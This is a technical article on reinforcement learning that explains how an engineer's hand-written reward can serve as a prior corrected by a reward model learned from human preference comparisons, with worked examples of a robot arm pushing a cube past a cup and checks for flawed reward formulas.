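# Hand-written task rewards as prior knowledge for learning a reward model from preferences

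## Background: written rewards, learned rewards and why they are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other program that acts, by trial and error. At every step, the robot receives a number, called a reward, that rates what it did, and a training algorithm shifts its behaviour towards collecting higher rewards. An engineer can write a formula for the reward, or a neural network can learn it from people's choices of the better clip in pairs of short clips of the robot. The two methods can also be combined by starting with the engineer's formula and using people's choices to correct it. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) proposed versions of this combination at about the same time.

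### A cube, a mark and a cup

Suppose a robot arm must push a cube to a mark 40 centimetres away on a table without hitting a cup halfway between the two. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the positions of the hand, cube, cup and mark. An *action* is what the arm does in one time step, such as moving its hand a few centimetres to the left. After each action, the state changes and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, or trajectory, usually discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. A *policy* is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) formalises this setup as a Markov decision process, in which the next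 state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the engineer writes the obvious reward, the negative of the distance in metres between cube and mark, and the cube moves 10 centimetres per step. Over five steps, a straight push leaves the cube 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0 metres from the mark, for an undiscounted return of −0.60, but it knocks the cup to the floor. A detour that passes 15 centimetres to the side of the cup leaves the cube about 0.33, 0.27, 0.20, 0.10 and 0 metres away, for a return of −0.89. The straight push scores higher because the formula doesn't include the cup, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will train the arm to knock the cup over.

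The *true reward* expresses what the person wants. Here it would include a penalty for touching the cup. Nobody has the true reward written down outside of simulations.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that later work follows. The robot acts for a while under its current policy. Software cuts short *segments*, one to two seconds long in that paper, from the recorded behaviour and shows a person two of them. The person picks the better one, calls a tie, or says the two can't be compared, in which case the software discards the pair. Each recorded judgement is one *comparison*. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to every state and action so that the rewards in a preferred segment add up to more than those in the other segment. The policy trains on these rewards,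 and the software draws new pairs from the resulting behaviour.

They asked for comparisons because people give them more consistently than absolute scores. On the simulated robots, networks that predicted comparisons also worked much better than networks that predicted scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied widely.

The link between rewards and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired contests. Write $\hat r$ for the network's reward and $\hat R(A)$ for its sum over the steps of segment $A$. The model assumes that the person prefers $A$ to $B$ with probability

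$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \hat R(A)}{\exp \hat R(A) + \exp \hat R(B)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))\big)}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

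$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(A,B,y)} \big[\, y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y) \log P(B \succ A) \,\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if the person chose $B$, and ½ for a tie.

Let $A$ be the detour and $B$ the straight push, and suppose that early in training the network's outputs equal the negative distance. The outputs sum to −0.89 for the detour and −0.60 for the straight push. The difference is −0.29, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the detour is $1/(1+e^{0.29})$, about 43%. The person does prefer the detour, so the loss on this comparison is $-\log 0.43$, about 0.85. If training lowers the network's output by 1 on each of the two steps in which the cube shoves the cup, the straight push sums to −2.60 and the difference becomes 1.71. The probability then rises to 85% and the loss falls to 0.17.

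However, that one comparison doesn't identify the cup as the reason for the preference. The loss depends only on the two sums, so the network could lower it just as well by raising its reward for curved paths in general. Separating the two explanations requires further comparisons, such as one between a curved push that hits the cup and a curved push that misses it. This is one reason the method needs so many comparisons.

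The model also leaves the overall level of the reward open. Add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step. If both segments have $H$ steps, both sums grow by $Hc$ and

$$\big(\hat R(A) + Hc\big) - \big(\hat R(B) + Hc\big) = \hat R(A) - \hat R(B).$$

With $c = 10$ and five steps, the sums in the example become 49.11 and 49.40, but the probability is still 43%. No number of comparisons between segments of equal length can determine $c$. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescale the learned reward to zero mean and a fixed spread before training on it.

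*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) explains that the constant can change which policy is best unless all trajectories from a given state have the same length. For example, if an attempt ends as soon as the cube reaches the mark, a bonus of 1 per step rewards the arm for never getting there. Christiano's group avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) instead treats a finished attempt as continuing forever in a final state with zero reward. In one rival model of how people choose, they judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. The constant then does affect the predicted choices, so comparisons carry information about it. Work on correcting written rewards mostly uses summed rewards and the Bradley-Terry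 model.

### PEBBLE

Cao and colleagues build on PEBBLE, a method that Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) designed to get more out of each comparison. It addresses two weaknesses of the original loop.

At the start of training, the policy moves the arm at random, so a person comparing two clips has little basis for choosing between them. PEBBLE therefore begins with a phase of unsupervised exploration, without human comparisons, which lasts 10,000 time steps in the published experiments. During this phase, the robot is rewarded for novelty, measured as the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the $k$-th nearest state among those it has already visited. It learns to reach many different states, so the first clips that people see show a range of behaviour.

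The other weakness is that the method wastes old experience. Christiano's group used training algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, because these still work when the learned reward keeps changing. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. Each stored reward comes from the version of the reward network that was current at the time, so it becomes outdated when the network is updated. PEBBLE therefore recomputes all the stored rewards after every update. On a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance considerably, and the exploration phase improved it further.

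After the exploration phase, the software alternates between updating the reward model and training the policy. At fixed intervals it collects a batch of comparisons (64 every 2,400 steps on the easier arm tasks), preferring pairs for which the predicted probability is close to one half. It then refits the reward model, an ensemble of three small networks with outputs bounded between −1 and 1, and relabels the buffer. On six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer, PEBBLE matched SAC trained directly on the true reward. Researchers still use PEBBLE as a point of comparison, for instance Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *SPEAR*.

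### Scripted teachers

In most of these experiments, a program called a *scripted teacher* answers the questions instead of a person. The researcher takes a simulated task that comes with a reward, treats that reward as the true one and hides it from the robot. The program adds up the reward over each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger sum. It can answer any number of questions immediately, and the researcher can easily measure how well the trained robot does because the true reward is known.

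The scripted teacher's answers come from the task's true reward, which is missing in practice, and Wu and colleagues call the arrangement unrealistic for that reason. A perfect scripted teacher is also more consistent than any person. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of teachers with simulated human failings. One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, one picks at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and one puts more weight on the end of the clip. PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano's method both did fairly well with correct answers but often did poorly with the first two teachers.

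Real people can be better or worse teachers than the program. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that several older methods scored better with scripted teachers than with human ones on some easy tasks, and warns that scripted evaluations can mislead. Christiano and colleagues found that human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, depending on the robot. On one task, with a simulated four-legged "ant", people did clearly better than the program, apparently because they had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which was a useful hint. The number of comparisons needed from a scripted teacher is best treated as a rough estimate of the number needed from a person, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

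### What each source lacks

The distance reward failed on the cup because it left something out, and such omissions are common even in rewards that experts have used for years. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's standard reward, and it reached the maximum score by walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 comparisons from a person, it walked on both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a traffic controller rewarded for the mean speed of vehicles, which can score well by having cars block the on-ramps of a motorway. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores high on the written or learned reward but low on the true one.

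An engineer could fall back on a reward that is hard to get wrong, such as 1 when the cube is on the mark with the cup still standing and 0 otherwise. But an arm that moves at random almost never earns the 1, so it has almost nothing to learn from. According to Hejna and Sadigh (2022) in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, a reward that guides the robot at every step has to combine several objectives into one number, and this introduces mistakes the robot can exploit. Engineers usually respond by training the robot, watching what goes wrong, editing the formula and training again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that this can eventually work but is slow and requires expertise that many people with a task to automate don't have.

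Collecting comparisons removes the need to write a reward formula, but it takes time. The *feedback budget* is the total number of comparisons that can be collected for a task, and published budgets for robot arms are large. Christiano's paid contractors took three to five seconds per answer, so a budget can be converted into hours.

| Source | Tasks | Comparisons per task | Hours at 3–5 seconds each |
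|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Four easier arm tasks | 2,500–10,000 | 2–14 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE | Sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer | 25,000–50,000 | 21–69 |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Two arm tasks | 10,000–20,000 | 8–28 |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref | Two walking tasks | 500–2,000 | 0.4–3 |
| Cao and colleagues | Arm tasks, standard schedule | 5,000 | 4–7 |

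Some behaviours require far fewer comparisons. Using PEBBLE, a person taught a simulated one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50. The labour can also be inexpensive. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 answers at about $36 at minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. But the person has to be there while the robot trains. When Christiano's group collected all comparisons at the beginning, the learned reward captured only part of the task, and the policy found strange ways to maximise that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Someone must therefore sit through every training run for every new task, and again whenever the engineer changes something and starts over.

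Arm tasks need a lot of feedback partly because they come in stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that nobody can give feedback on where an object should go until the robot has learned to get hold of it. Before anyone can give feedback on the cup, the hand has to find the cube and start pushing, and under PEBBLE the comparisons have to teach that too. Wu and colleagues replace the person with a vision-language model, a program that judges images against a written description of the task, but they face a similar circular problem. Useful comparisons require behaviour related to the task, learning that behaviour requires a reward, and the reward is supposed to come from the comparisons. Each question to the model also takes computing time, and the model often returns no answer when two clips look alike.

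Yet the engineer's formula handles the first stages well. One line of code can specify that the cube belongs on the mark, so no comparisons are needed to teach this. We call the formula the *prior reward* $r^0$, since it is available before any comparison, and use the comparisons only to fit a *learned correction* $g$. The robot then trains on the *combined reward* $r^0 + g$, which Cao and colleagues call a residual reward model. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe, this form can represent any true reward $r$, because $r$ equals $r^0$ plus the difference $r - r^0$. The hope is that the difference is easier to learn than $r$ itself. For the cube, the difference can be zero except at steps where something touches the cup. If the engineer had measured the distance to the wrong mark, the correction would have to change the reward almost everywhere on the table, and much more would have to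 be learned from comparisons.

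## Writing a distance-to-target reward and knowing what it says

The cube example uses the negative distance between cube and mark, which is one of several formulas that engineers use. All of them give the highest reward when the cube is on the mark and less as it gets farther away, but they differ in how much the reward changes with each centimetre. This matters for a prior reward because the robot trains on the formula from the first step, before anyone has compared anything. The formula's sums also go into the Bradley-Terry model, so it implies a probability for every comparison that a person might later make.

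### Common forms and their slopes

Let $d$ be the distance in metres between the object and its target. The plain form is $-d$ and the squared form is $-d^2$. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) combines the squared form with a logarithm. In its experiments, a PR2 robot learned tasks such as hanging a coat hanger on a rack and screwing a cap onto a bottle by minimising the cost

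$$\ell = w_2\, d^2 + w_{\log} \log(d^2 + \alpha) + w_u \lVert u \rVert^2$$

at each step, so the reward is $-\ell$. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the logarithm finite at the target. The vector $u$ holds the motor commands, so the last term discourages effort. The squared term is there to pull the hand in from far away, and the logarithm to get the object placed exactly.

A bounded reward such as $1-\tanh(10d)$ equals 1 at the target and approaches 0 far from it. Cao and colleagues build the true reward for their simulated pushing and lifting tasks from terms like this.

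The slope of a reward is the amount it changes per metre of movement. The table gives the slopes at three distances, with $\alpha$ set to 0.0001 for illustration and the logarithm taken on its own. The last two columns compare pairs of 50-step segments in which the cube sits still, nearer to the mark in one segment than in the other. They show the difference in summed reward and, in brackets, the Bradley-Terry model's probability that a person prefers the segment with the nearer cube.

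| Reward | Slope at 40 cm | Slope at 5 cm | Slope at 1 cm | 1 cm against 5 cm | 30 cm against 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 (88%) | 5.0 (99%) |
| $-d^2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.12 (53%) | 3.5 (97%) |
| $-\log(d^2+0.0001)$ | 5 | 38 | 100 | 128 (almost 100%) | 29 (almost 100%) |
| $1-\tanh(10d)$ | 0.013 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 18 (almost 100%) | 0.21 (55%) |

With a squared-distance reward, holding the cube 1 cm from the target rather than 5 cm earns $0.05^2 - 0.01^2 = 0.0024$ more per step, or 0.12 over a 50-step segment. The logistic function converts this difference to a 53% probability that the closer segment is preferred. With plain distance, the same 4 cm difference earns 0.04 more per step, or 2.0 over the segment, which gives a probability of 88%.

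Whether 53% is a bad prediction depends on the task. If the cube has to drop into a slot, a person will pick the 1 cm segment nearly every time, and the reward model will have to learn almost all of that preference from the comparisons. In the pushing task from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an attempt succeeds if the box ends up within 7 cm of its target, so both segments would succeed and a near-even prediction like 53% would be about right.

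A shallow slope near the target can also slow training. In simulations in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, a squared penalty worked well for teaching an arm to insert a peg into a hole in two dimensions, but in three dimensions the arm took longer to get the peg all the way in unless the penalty also included a term that behaves like plain distance.

The bounded form has the opposite weakness. It is steep over the last few centimetres, but moving a cube from 40 cm to 30 cm away adds almost nothing to the reward. The factor of 10 sets this range, and at 10 cm the reward is 76% below its maximum. A smaller factor would extend the range but make the reward less steep near the target. The logarithm is steeper than the other forms at all three distances in the table, though its slope decreases once $d$ is smaller than $\sqrt{\alpha}$, here 1 cm.

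### Metres and centimetres

Suppose the engineer now measures in centimetres instead of metres. Plain distance grows by a factor of 100 and squared distance by a factor of 10,000. The difference between the two segments at 1 cm and 5 cm becomes 200 under plain distance and 1,200 under squared distance, so both forms predict a preference with near certainty. In metres, the squared form gave the smaller difference and predicted almost no preference.

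Multiplying a whole reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, although SAC does respond to the scale because it adds a bonus for varied actions. But changing the units of distance can change the best policy when the reward includes other terms. In the cube example, with distances in metres, a penalty of 1 for each of the two steps in which the cube shoves the cup was enough to make the detour score higher, at −0.89 against −2.60 for the straight push. In centimetres, the distances sum to −89 for the detour and −60 for the straight push. The same penalty only lowers the straight push to −62, so the arm knocks the cup over again. A bounded learned correction can also be too small to change which path scores higher.

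Reward formulas that contain a length scale also need their constants converted. If an engineer switches to centimetres but leaves $1-\tanh(10d)$ unchanged, the reward is practically zero 1 cm from the target. With the logarithmic reward, if $\alpha$ is converted along with $d$, the new unit only adds a constant, so differences between rewards stay the same.

Anyone who copies a formula like this has to copy its unit of distance too, because the effect of the weights depends on it. For the PR2, the weights are 0.001 for the squared term and 1 for the logarithm, so the two slopes are equal where $d^2+\alpha = 1000$, at a distance of about 32. If the unit is the centimetre, the squared term has the steeper slope beyond 32 cm, which suits a table. If it is the metre, the squared term has almost no effect anywhere within the robot's reach.

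### Two terms for a pushing task

The PR2 started its tasks with the object already in its gripper, so moving the hand moved the object. The arm in the cube example starts with an empty hand. Until it touches the cube, the cube stays 40 cm from the mark and the reward is −0.4 per step whatever the arm does, so the reward gives the arm no guidance on how to reach the cube.

Engineers therefore usually add a term for the hand. With $h$, $o$ and $g$ for the positions of hand, object and goal, the sum is

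$$r^0 = \underbrace{-\lVert h - o \rVert}_{\text{hand-to-object term}} \; \underbrace{-\,\lVert o - g \rVert}_{\text{object-to-goal term}}.$$

Cao and colleagues test each term alone and the sum of both as priors. The hand-to-object term rewards approaching the cube and staying close to it. An arm that rests its hand against the cube for the whole attempt gets nearly the maximum reward from this term, wherever the cube is. The object-to-goal term rewards moving the cube towards the goal, however it gets there. Experiments are needed to determine which term helps more as a prior.

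In the plain sum, a centimetre of hand movement is worth exactly as much as a centimetre of cube movement. That is a choice, even if the engineer never thought about it. In the bounded reward for pushing and lifting, Cao's group made a different one and gave the object-to-goal term three times the weight:

$$r = 3\big(1-\tanh(10\lVert o-g\rVert)\big) + \big(1-\tanh(10\lVert h-o\rVert)\big).$$

Neither term includes the cup. They leave out several other things that a person watching the robot would notice:

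- **Contact.** A hand hovering 5 cm above the centre of the cube scores the same as a hand pressed against its side, 5 cm from the centre.
- **Orientation.** A cube that arrives twisted by 45 degrees scores the same as one that arrives square. The PR2's cost covers orientation because it measures the distance of three points on the hand from their targets, and three points fix a pose.
- **Force.** The arm can grind the cube into the table as it pushes. The PR2's penalty on motor commands limits effort, which is related to contact force but not the same.
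- **Speed.** Every step away from the mark costs reward, so the sum favours hurrying, and a hard shove costs nothing extra if the cube still stops on the mark. For the bottle cap, the PR2's cost had an additional term that penalised the wrist for turning faster or slower than a set speed.

The reward also needs a way to measure these distances. A simulator gives the cube's exact position. For their real robot arm, Cao and colleagues attached a printed marker to the cube and tracked it with external cameras. In simulated tasks where the robot saw only camera images, they instead measured the hand's distance to the object's initial position, which matches its distance to the object only until the object moves.

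### When progress starts with a step back

The two terms also leave out the route the hand should take. Suppose the hand starts between the cube and the mark. Moving straight to the near side of the cube shortens the hand-to-object distance fastest, but from there the hand can only push the cube away from the mark. To push it toward the mark, the hand must back away and go around to the far side.

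Suppose the centres of the hand and cube are 5 cm apart when they touch, and an attempt lasts 50 steps. If the hand stays on the wrong side, each step earns $-0.40-0.05=-0.45$, for a total of −22.5. If it spends six steps going round at a distance of 8 cm, pushes the cube to the mark in four steps and stays there, the total is about −5.7. The good behaviour therefore scores far higher than the bad one. But an arm that starts to go round, gives up after six steps and returns to where it was scores −22.7, slightly worse than if it had stayed put. A training algorithm that tries small changes and keeps the ones that raise the total will therefore reject moves away from the cube.

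Staying on the wrong side is a *local optimum*, meaning that every small change in behaviour lowers the return, although a large change would raise it a lot. The right behaviour earns the highest return here, unlike in the cup example, where a behaviour nobody wants does. Training fails to find the right behaviour, so better exploration can help without any change to the reward.

### Experiments with plain distance rewards

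Andrychowicz and colleagues ran an early test of such rewards, with often discouraging results. A simulated arm had to push a box to a target, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or pick up a box and hold it in the air. Their method, Hindsight Experience Replay, stores a second copy of each attempt with the target changed to where the object ended up, so even a miss provides an example of success. With a reward of 0 for success and −1 otherwise, a standard training algorithm called DDPG solved none of the three tasks on its own, but solved all of them almost perfectly with hindsight replay.

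They then replaced this sparse reward with

$$r = \lambda \lVert g - o \rVert^p - \lVert g - o' \rVert^p,$$

where $o$ and $o'$ are the object's positions before and after the action. With $\lambda=0$, this is the negative distance, plain for $p=1$ and squared for $p=2$. With $\lambda=1$, the robot earns the decrease in distance instead. The decreases add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, so a cube that sits still for 50 steps earns 0 whether it sits at 1 cm or at 5 cm. (This version is a close relative of potential-based shaping, a way of adding hints to a reward without changing which policy is best.)

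None of these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without hindsight replay. The squared distance performed best. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term that rewarded moving the gripper towards the object didn't make training succeed either, so the missing hand-to-object term can't fully explain the failures.

The paper offers two possible reasons. First, the robot was trained on the distance at every step, while success depended only on whether the box was close enough at the end. Second, a distance reward penalizes moving the box the wrong way. An arm that can't yet control the box will do this more often than not, so it may learn to leave the box alone, and the experimenters saw this in some runs. *ARCHER* (2018), which tested a modified version of hindsight replay, again found that the original version did poorly with a negative-distance reward.

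Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) studied the local optima in *Keeping Your Distance*. They gave an attempt a reward of 1 if it ended close enough to the goal, and minus its final distance from the goal otherwise. PPO, a standard algorithm, never reached the goal with this reward in two mazes where the way to the goal first leads away from it. In the simpler maze, it learned to enter a corridor that ended near the goal and stay there.

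Another of their tasks required no detour. The program moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched pixels on or off to reproduce a picture, and the distance was the number of wrong pixels. Early in training, most switches were mistakes and increased the distance, so the program learned never to switch anything, much as the arm had learned not to touch the box. It seems that a distance reward can create a trap even when a direct path exists, because early mistakes increase the distance.

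Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts from the same start towards the same goal. An attempt that fails receives

$$\min\big(0,\; -d(\text{end}, \text{goal}) + d(\text{end}, \text{other end})\big),$$

so ending far from the other attempt offsets the penalty for ending far from the goal. If one attempt gets stuck 10 cm from the goal, another that ends 30 cm from the goal and 35 cm from the stuck one receives 0 instead of −0.30. The attempt that got closer is left out of the training update unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other. With this change, PPO found the goal in every run of both mazes. In the longest U-shaped test mazes, though, success depended strongly on the setting for how near the two ends had to be. Trott and colleagues designed the method for pairs of attempts with the same start, which would be tedious to arrange on a real table, but they observed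 that it also works when the starts differ.

Later results for simple distance rewards are better. Cao and colleagues trained SAC on prior rewards, without comparisons, on two Meta-World tasks, pressing a button and unlocking a door. The best of these runs reached a success rate of 60%. A button and a lock can each move along only one path, so an arm has fewer ways to make things worse than it does with a loose box. The training algorithm also differed between the two studies, so we can't tell what caused the improvement. Together, the studies suggest that a distance reward is often good enough to get a robot to the right place and partway through the task, and that its chance of finishing depends on the obstacles and on how easily the object is knocked off course.

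### What a staged reward adds

Andrychowicz's group noted that successful work on difficult manipulation tasks without demonstrations usually relied on more complicated rewards. One for stacking bricks had five terms that needed careful weighting. Meta-World's rewards are of this kind, and its reward for Button-press is among the simplest. Cao and colleagues write it out in full. It uses a *tolerance function*, which turns a distance $x$ into a score between 0 and 1:

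$$L(x; b, m) = \begin{cases} 1 & x \le b \\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{1+9\left(\frac{x-b}{m}\right)^2} & x > b. \end{cases}$$

The score is 1 within the bound $b$ and has dropped to 0.1 at a distance $m$ beyond it. Let $d_h$ be the distance from hand to button and $d_b$ the distance the button still has to travel. The reward is

$$R = 2\,T\big(c,\; L(d_h;\, 0.05,\, d_h^{\text{start}})\big) + \begin{cases} 0 & d_h > 0.05 \\ 8\,L(d_b;\, 0.005,\, d_b^{\text{start}}) & d_h \le 0.05. \end{cases}$$

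The term with the factor 2 rewards reaching. The number $c$, between 0 and 1, measures how far the gripper is open or closed. $T$ is the Hamacher product, $T(a,b)=ab/(a+b-ab)$, which acts as a soft "and" because it is 0 if either input is 0 and equals the other input if one is 1. This term is therefore large only when the hand is near the button and the gripper is in the right state. The term with the factor 8 rewards pressing and is added only when the hand is within 5 cm of the button.

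Suppose the hand starts 25 cm from the button, the button has to travel 4 cm, and $c=1$. The reward is 0.3 at the start and 0.8 when the hand is 15 cm away. It jumps to 3.0 when the hand comes within 5 cm, rises to 5.5 when the button is halfway in, and reaches 10 when the button is within half a centimetre of fully pressed.

By comparison, the plain sum of two distances starts at −0.29, rises to −0.04 when the hand is on the button, and ends at 0. Reaching adds 0.25 and pressing only 0.04, so an arm that rests on the button without pressing it gets 86% of the possible improvement. Under the staged reward, most of the gain comes from pressing. The staged reward also divides each distance by its starting value, so it gives similar scores for near and far buttons. Its scores are also similar in metres and centimetres if the engineer converts the bounds.

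Other Meta-World rewards include some of what the two distance terms leave out. In Sweep-into, where the arm moves a puck into a hole, the puck's progress counts only to the extent that the gripper encloses the puck. Once the puck is within 5 cm of the target, the reward jumps to 10. In Door-open, the arm loses reward if its hand is too low while it is still more than 12 cm from the handle, which steers it to approach from above. The designer needs to know the particular door to write this route into the formula, and the formula would still not account for a cup on the table.

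The scale of a staged reward also matters. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) compared two generations of the benchmark's rewards. The older ones were adapted from a single pick-and-place reward with stages for reaching, grasping and moving, and could range from slightly below zero to about 1,200 per step. The newer ones run from 0 to 10 on every task. When one policy had to learn ten tasks at once, all the tested algorithms did better with the newer rewards, and the success rate of one, PaCo, rose from 26% to 74%. McLean and colleagues attribute this to the similar scales, which make it easier for a single network to predict returns across tasks. They found no clear advantage for the newer rewards with two algorithms that learn to adapt quickly to new tasks. Both generations are staged, so comparing them does little to test whether stages work better than plain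 distances.

Most scripted teachers also use these staged formulas as the true reward. In such an experiment, a prior made of distances lacks the stages, so the learned correction has to supply them. For an engineer with a real table, the prior is more likely to be missing something like the cup.

### Distances learned from video

When the arm has to go round the cube first, straight-line distance is a poor measure of how much of the task remains. The number of time steps a competent person would still need is a better one. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, trained networks to estimate this number using about 220,000 short clips of people handling objects. The network receives an image of the current situation and an image of the goal. One version predicts the time between them directly. Another maps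 images to points so that frames close in time lie close together, and uses the distance between the two points as the estimate. To push an object to the right, a person first has to reach its left side, so the clips include the movement around the object. The direct version can also predict different times for a change and its reverse, such as a shorter time for knocking something over than for standing it up again.

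Adding the learned distance to a success bonus sped up training. With the bonus alone, a simulated arm needed ten times as many samples to learn a pushing task and more than 18 times as many to learn to open a drawer. Basing the reward at each step on the remaining distance worked better than basing it on the decrease in distance.

Without the bonus, pushing failed because the arm moved its hand to where the hand was in the goal image and ignored the puck. The hand's position is a strong clue to how much time is left in a clip, so a network can rely on it too much. Drawer opening got stuck in the same way, and was again fixed by adding a stage, this time with an extra goal image of the gripper in the handle.

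Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, object to rewards learned from demonstrations more generally. They argue that a scene that looks more like the goal isn't always progress, and that such a reward is tied to the demonstrated solution and unreliable in situations the demonstrations never reach, which is where an untrained robot spends its time. They instead trained a network to reproduce Meta-World's staged rewards from camera images, using both expert and random behaviour on 24 tasks. On new pairs of images, the network picked the one with the higher reward more than 80% of the time over most of the range of reward differences. It did worse on some pairs that look almost the same but have very different rewards, such as the moments just before and after an object slips out of the gripper. The network removes the need to track the object's position, but someone still has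 to write the staged rewards for the training tasks.

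## Checking the written reward before training on it

Mistakes in the prior reward are easiest to find before any training, whoever wrote it. An engineer can catch some by reading the formula and others by calculating the total reward it gives to a few imagined attempts at the task. Once training has started, finding mistakes requires someone to watch and judge recorded behaviour, which takes more time.

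### A walking reward that pays for standing still

Cao and colleagues also tested their method on simulated walking, where GPT-5 wrote one of the priors. They gave it a one-line description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the benchmark's own reward. They sampled five answers, kept the one that ran best and never revised it. Let $v$ be the walker's forward speed in metres per second, $u$ the uprightness of its torso (1 when upright, −1 when upside down) and $z$ the height of the torso in metres. The formula is

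$$r = e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{v-1}{0.25}\right)^2} + 0.5\cdot\frac{u+1}{2} + 0.5\, e^{-\frac12\left(\frac{z-1.2}{0.2}\right)^2}.$$

The written reward adds terms for speed, uprightness and height, which all belong in a walking reward. A walker that stands still at full height gets 0.5 for uprightness, 0.5 for height and almost nothing for speed, for a total of 1.0 out of a possible 2.0. The benchmark's own reward instead multiplies a posture score by $(5m+1)/6$, where $m$ is the speed capped at 1, so standing still gets one sixth of the maximum.

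Walking at 1 metre per second still earns the most under GPT-5's formula, so a perfect training algorithm would find it. The difficulty is getting started, because speeding up from a standstill to 0.25 metres per second adds only 0.011 to the reward. If the torso dips by 5 centimetres during those first steps, the height term falls by 0.015, which outweighs the gain. Under the benchmark's reward, the same increase in speed more than doubles the score, from 0.17 to 0.38. GPT-5's formula also penalises walking faster than 1 metre per second, which the task allows. At 1.5 metres per second the walker earns 1.14, hardly more than it earns for standing.

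According to Cao and colleagues, these flaws made learning slower than it was with a simpler prior that only rewarded staying upright, although GPT-5's rewards were the best priors on the arm tasks. Anyone could have found the main flaw in a few minutes by calculating the reward the formula gives for doing nothing.

### Returns for imagined attempts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this kind of reading into eight checks and applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars. Four of the checks find actual faults in the reward: it rewards a method instead of an outcome, it ranks two attempts differently from how people would, it permits too much risk, or trained policies exploit a loophole in it. The other four look for warning signs: an outcome may be missing or counted twice, the designer may have tuned the reward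 by trial and error, or the published description may be incomplete.

A prior with a hand-to-object term fails the first check by design, since touching the cube is only a way to get it to the mark. Knox and colleagues recommend writing such guidance separately from the outcomes that matter. It's worth at least noting which terms in a prior reward are guidance, because those are the most likely to need correcting.

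To check the ranking, they compared a drive in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked, which everyone would agree is better. Of the nine rewards for which they could calculate both returns, seven gave the crash a higher return.

The check on risk takes one more line of arithmetic. Take a failed attempt $A$, doing nothing $B$ and a successful attempt $C$, and find the chance of success $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between trying and doing nothing:

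$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A),$$

where $G$ is the return. In the cube example, the detour scored −0.89 and the straight push, with a total penalty of 2 for shoving the cup, scored −2.60. An arm that doesn't move scores −0.4 on each of five steps, or −2.0. Solving for $p$ gives 0.35, so this reward favours trying even if the arm knocks the cup over nearly two times in three. If the cup's owner would accept one accident in twenty, the penalty has to total about 22 instead of 2. A penalty that is large enough to favour the detour can still be far too small for a clumsy arm.

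None of the nine driving rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, though one of the nine was for a racing game. One objection to a heavy crash penalty is that it can teach an untrained car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a reasonably good policy or raise the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

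*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can verify by hand that a reward encourages no undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. The same is true in a domain as simple as a table with a cube on it. The checks can therefore reveal faults in a reward but can't prove that it has none.

### A step that can be held for ever

Some mistakes only appear when the robot can repeat something. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study rewards that pay for a useful intermediate step as if it were worth something in itself. Their example has three states in a loop:

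- In the common state, the reward is 0. Trying to move on succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step.
- In the middle state, the reward is −1. The program can stay there or move on to the goal.
- In the goal state, the reward is a large number $M$. The next step always leads back to the common state.

A policy's score is its average reward per step over an endless run. The best policy always moves on and averages $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. The worst policy goes to the middle state and stays there, averaging −1.

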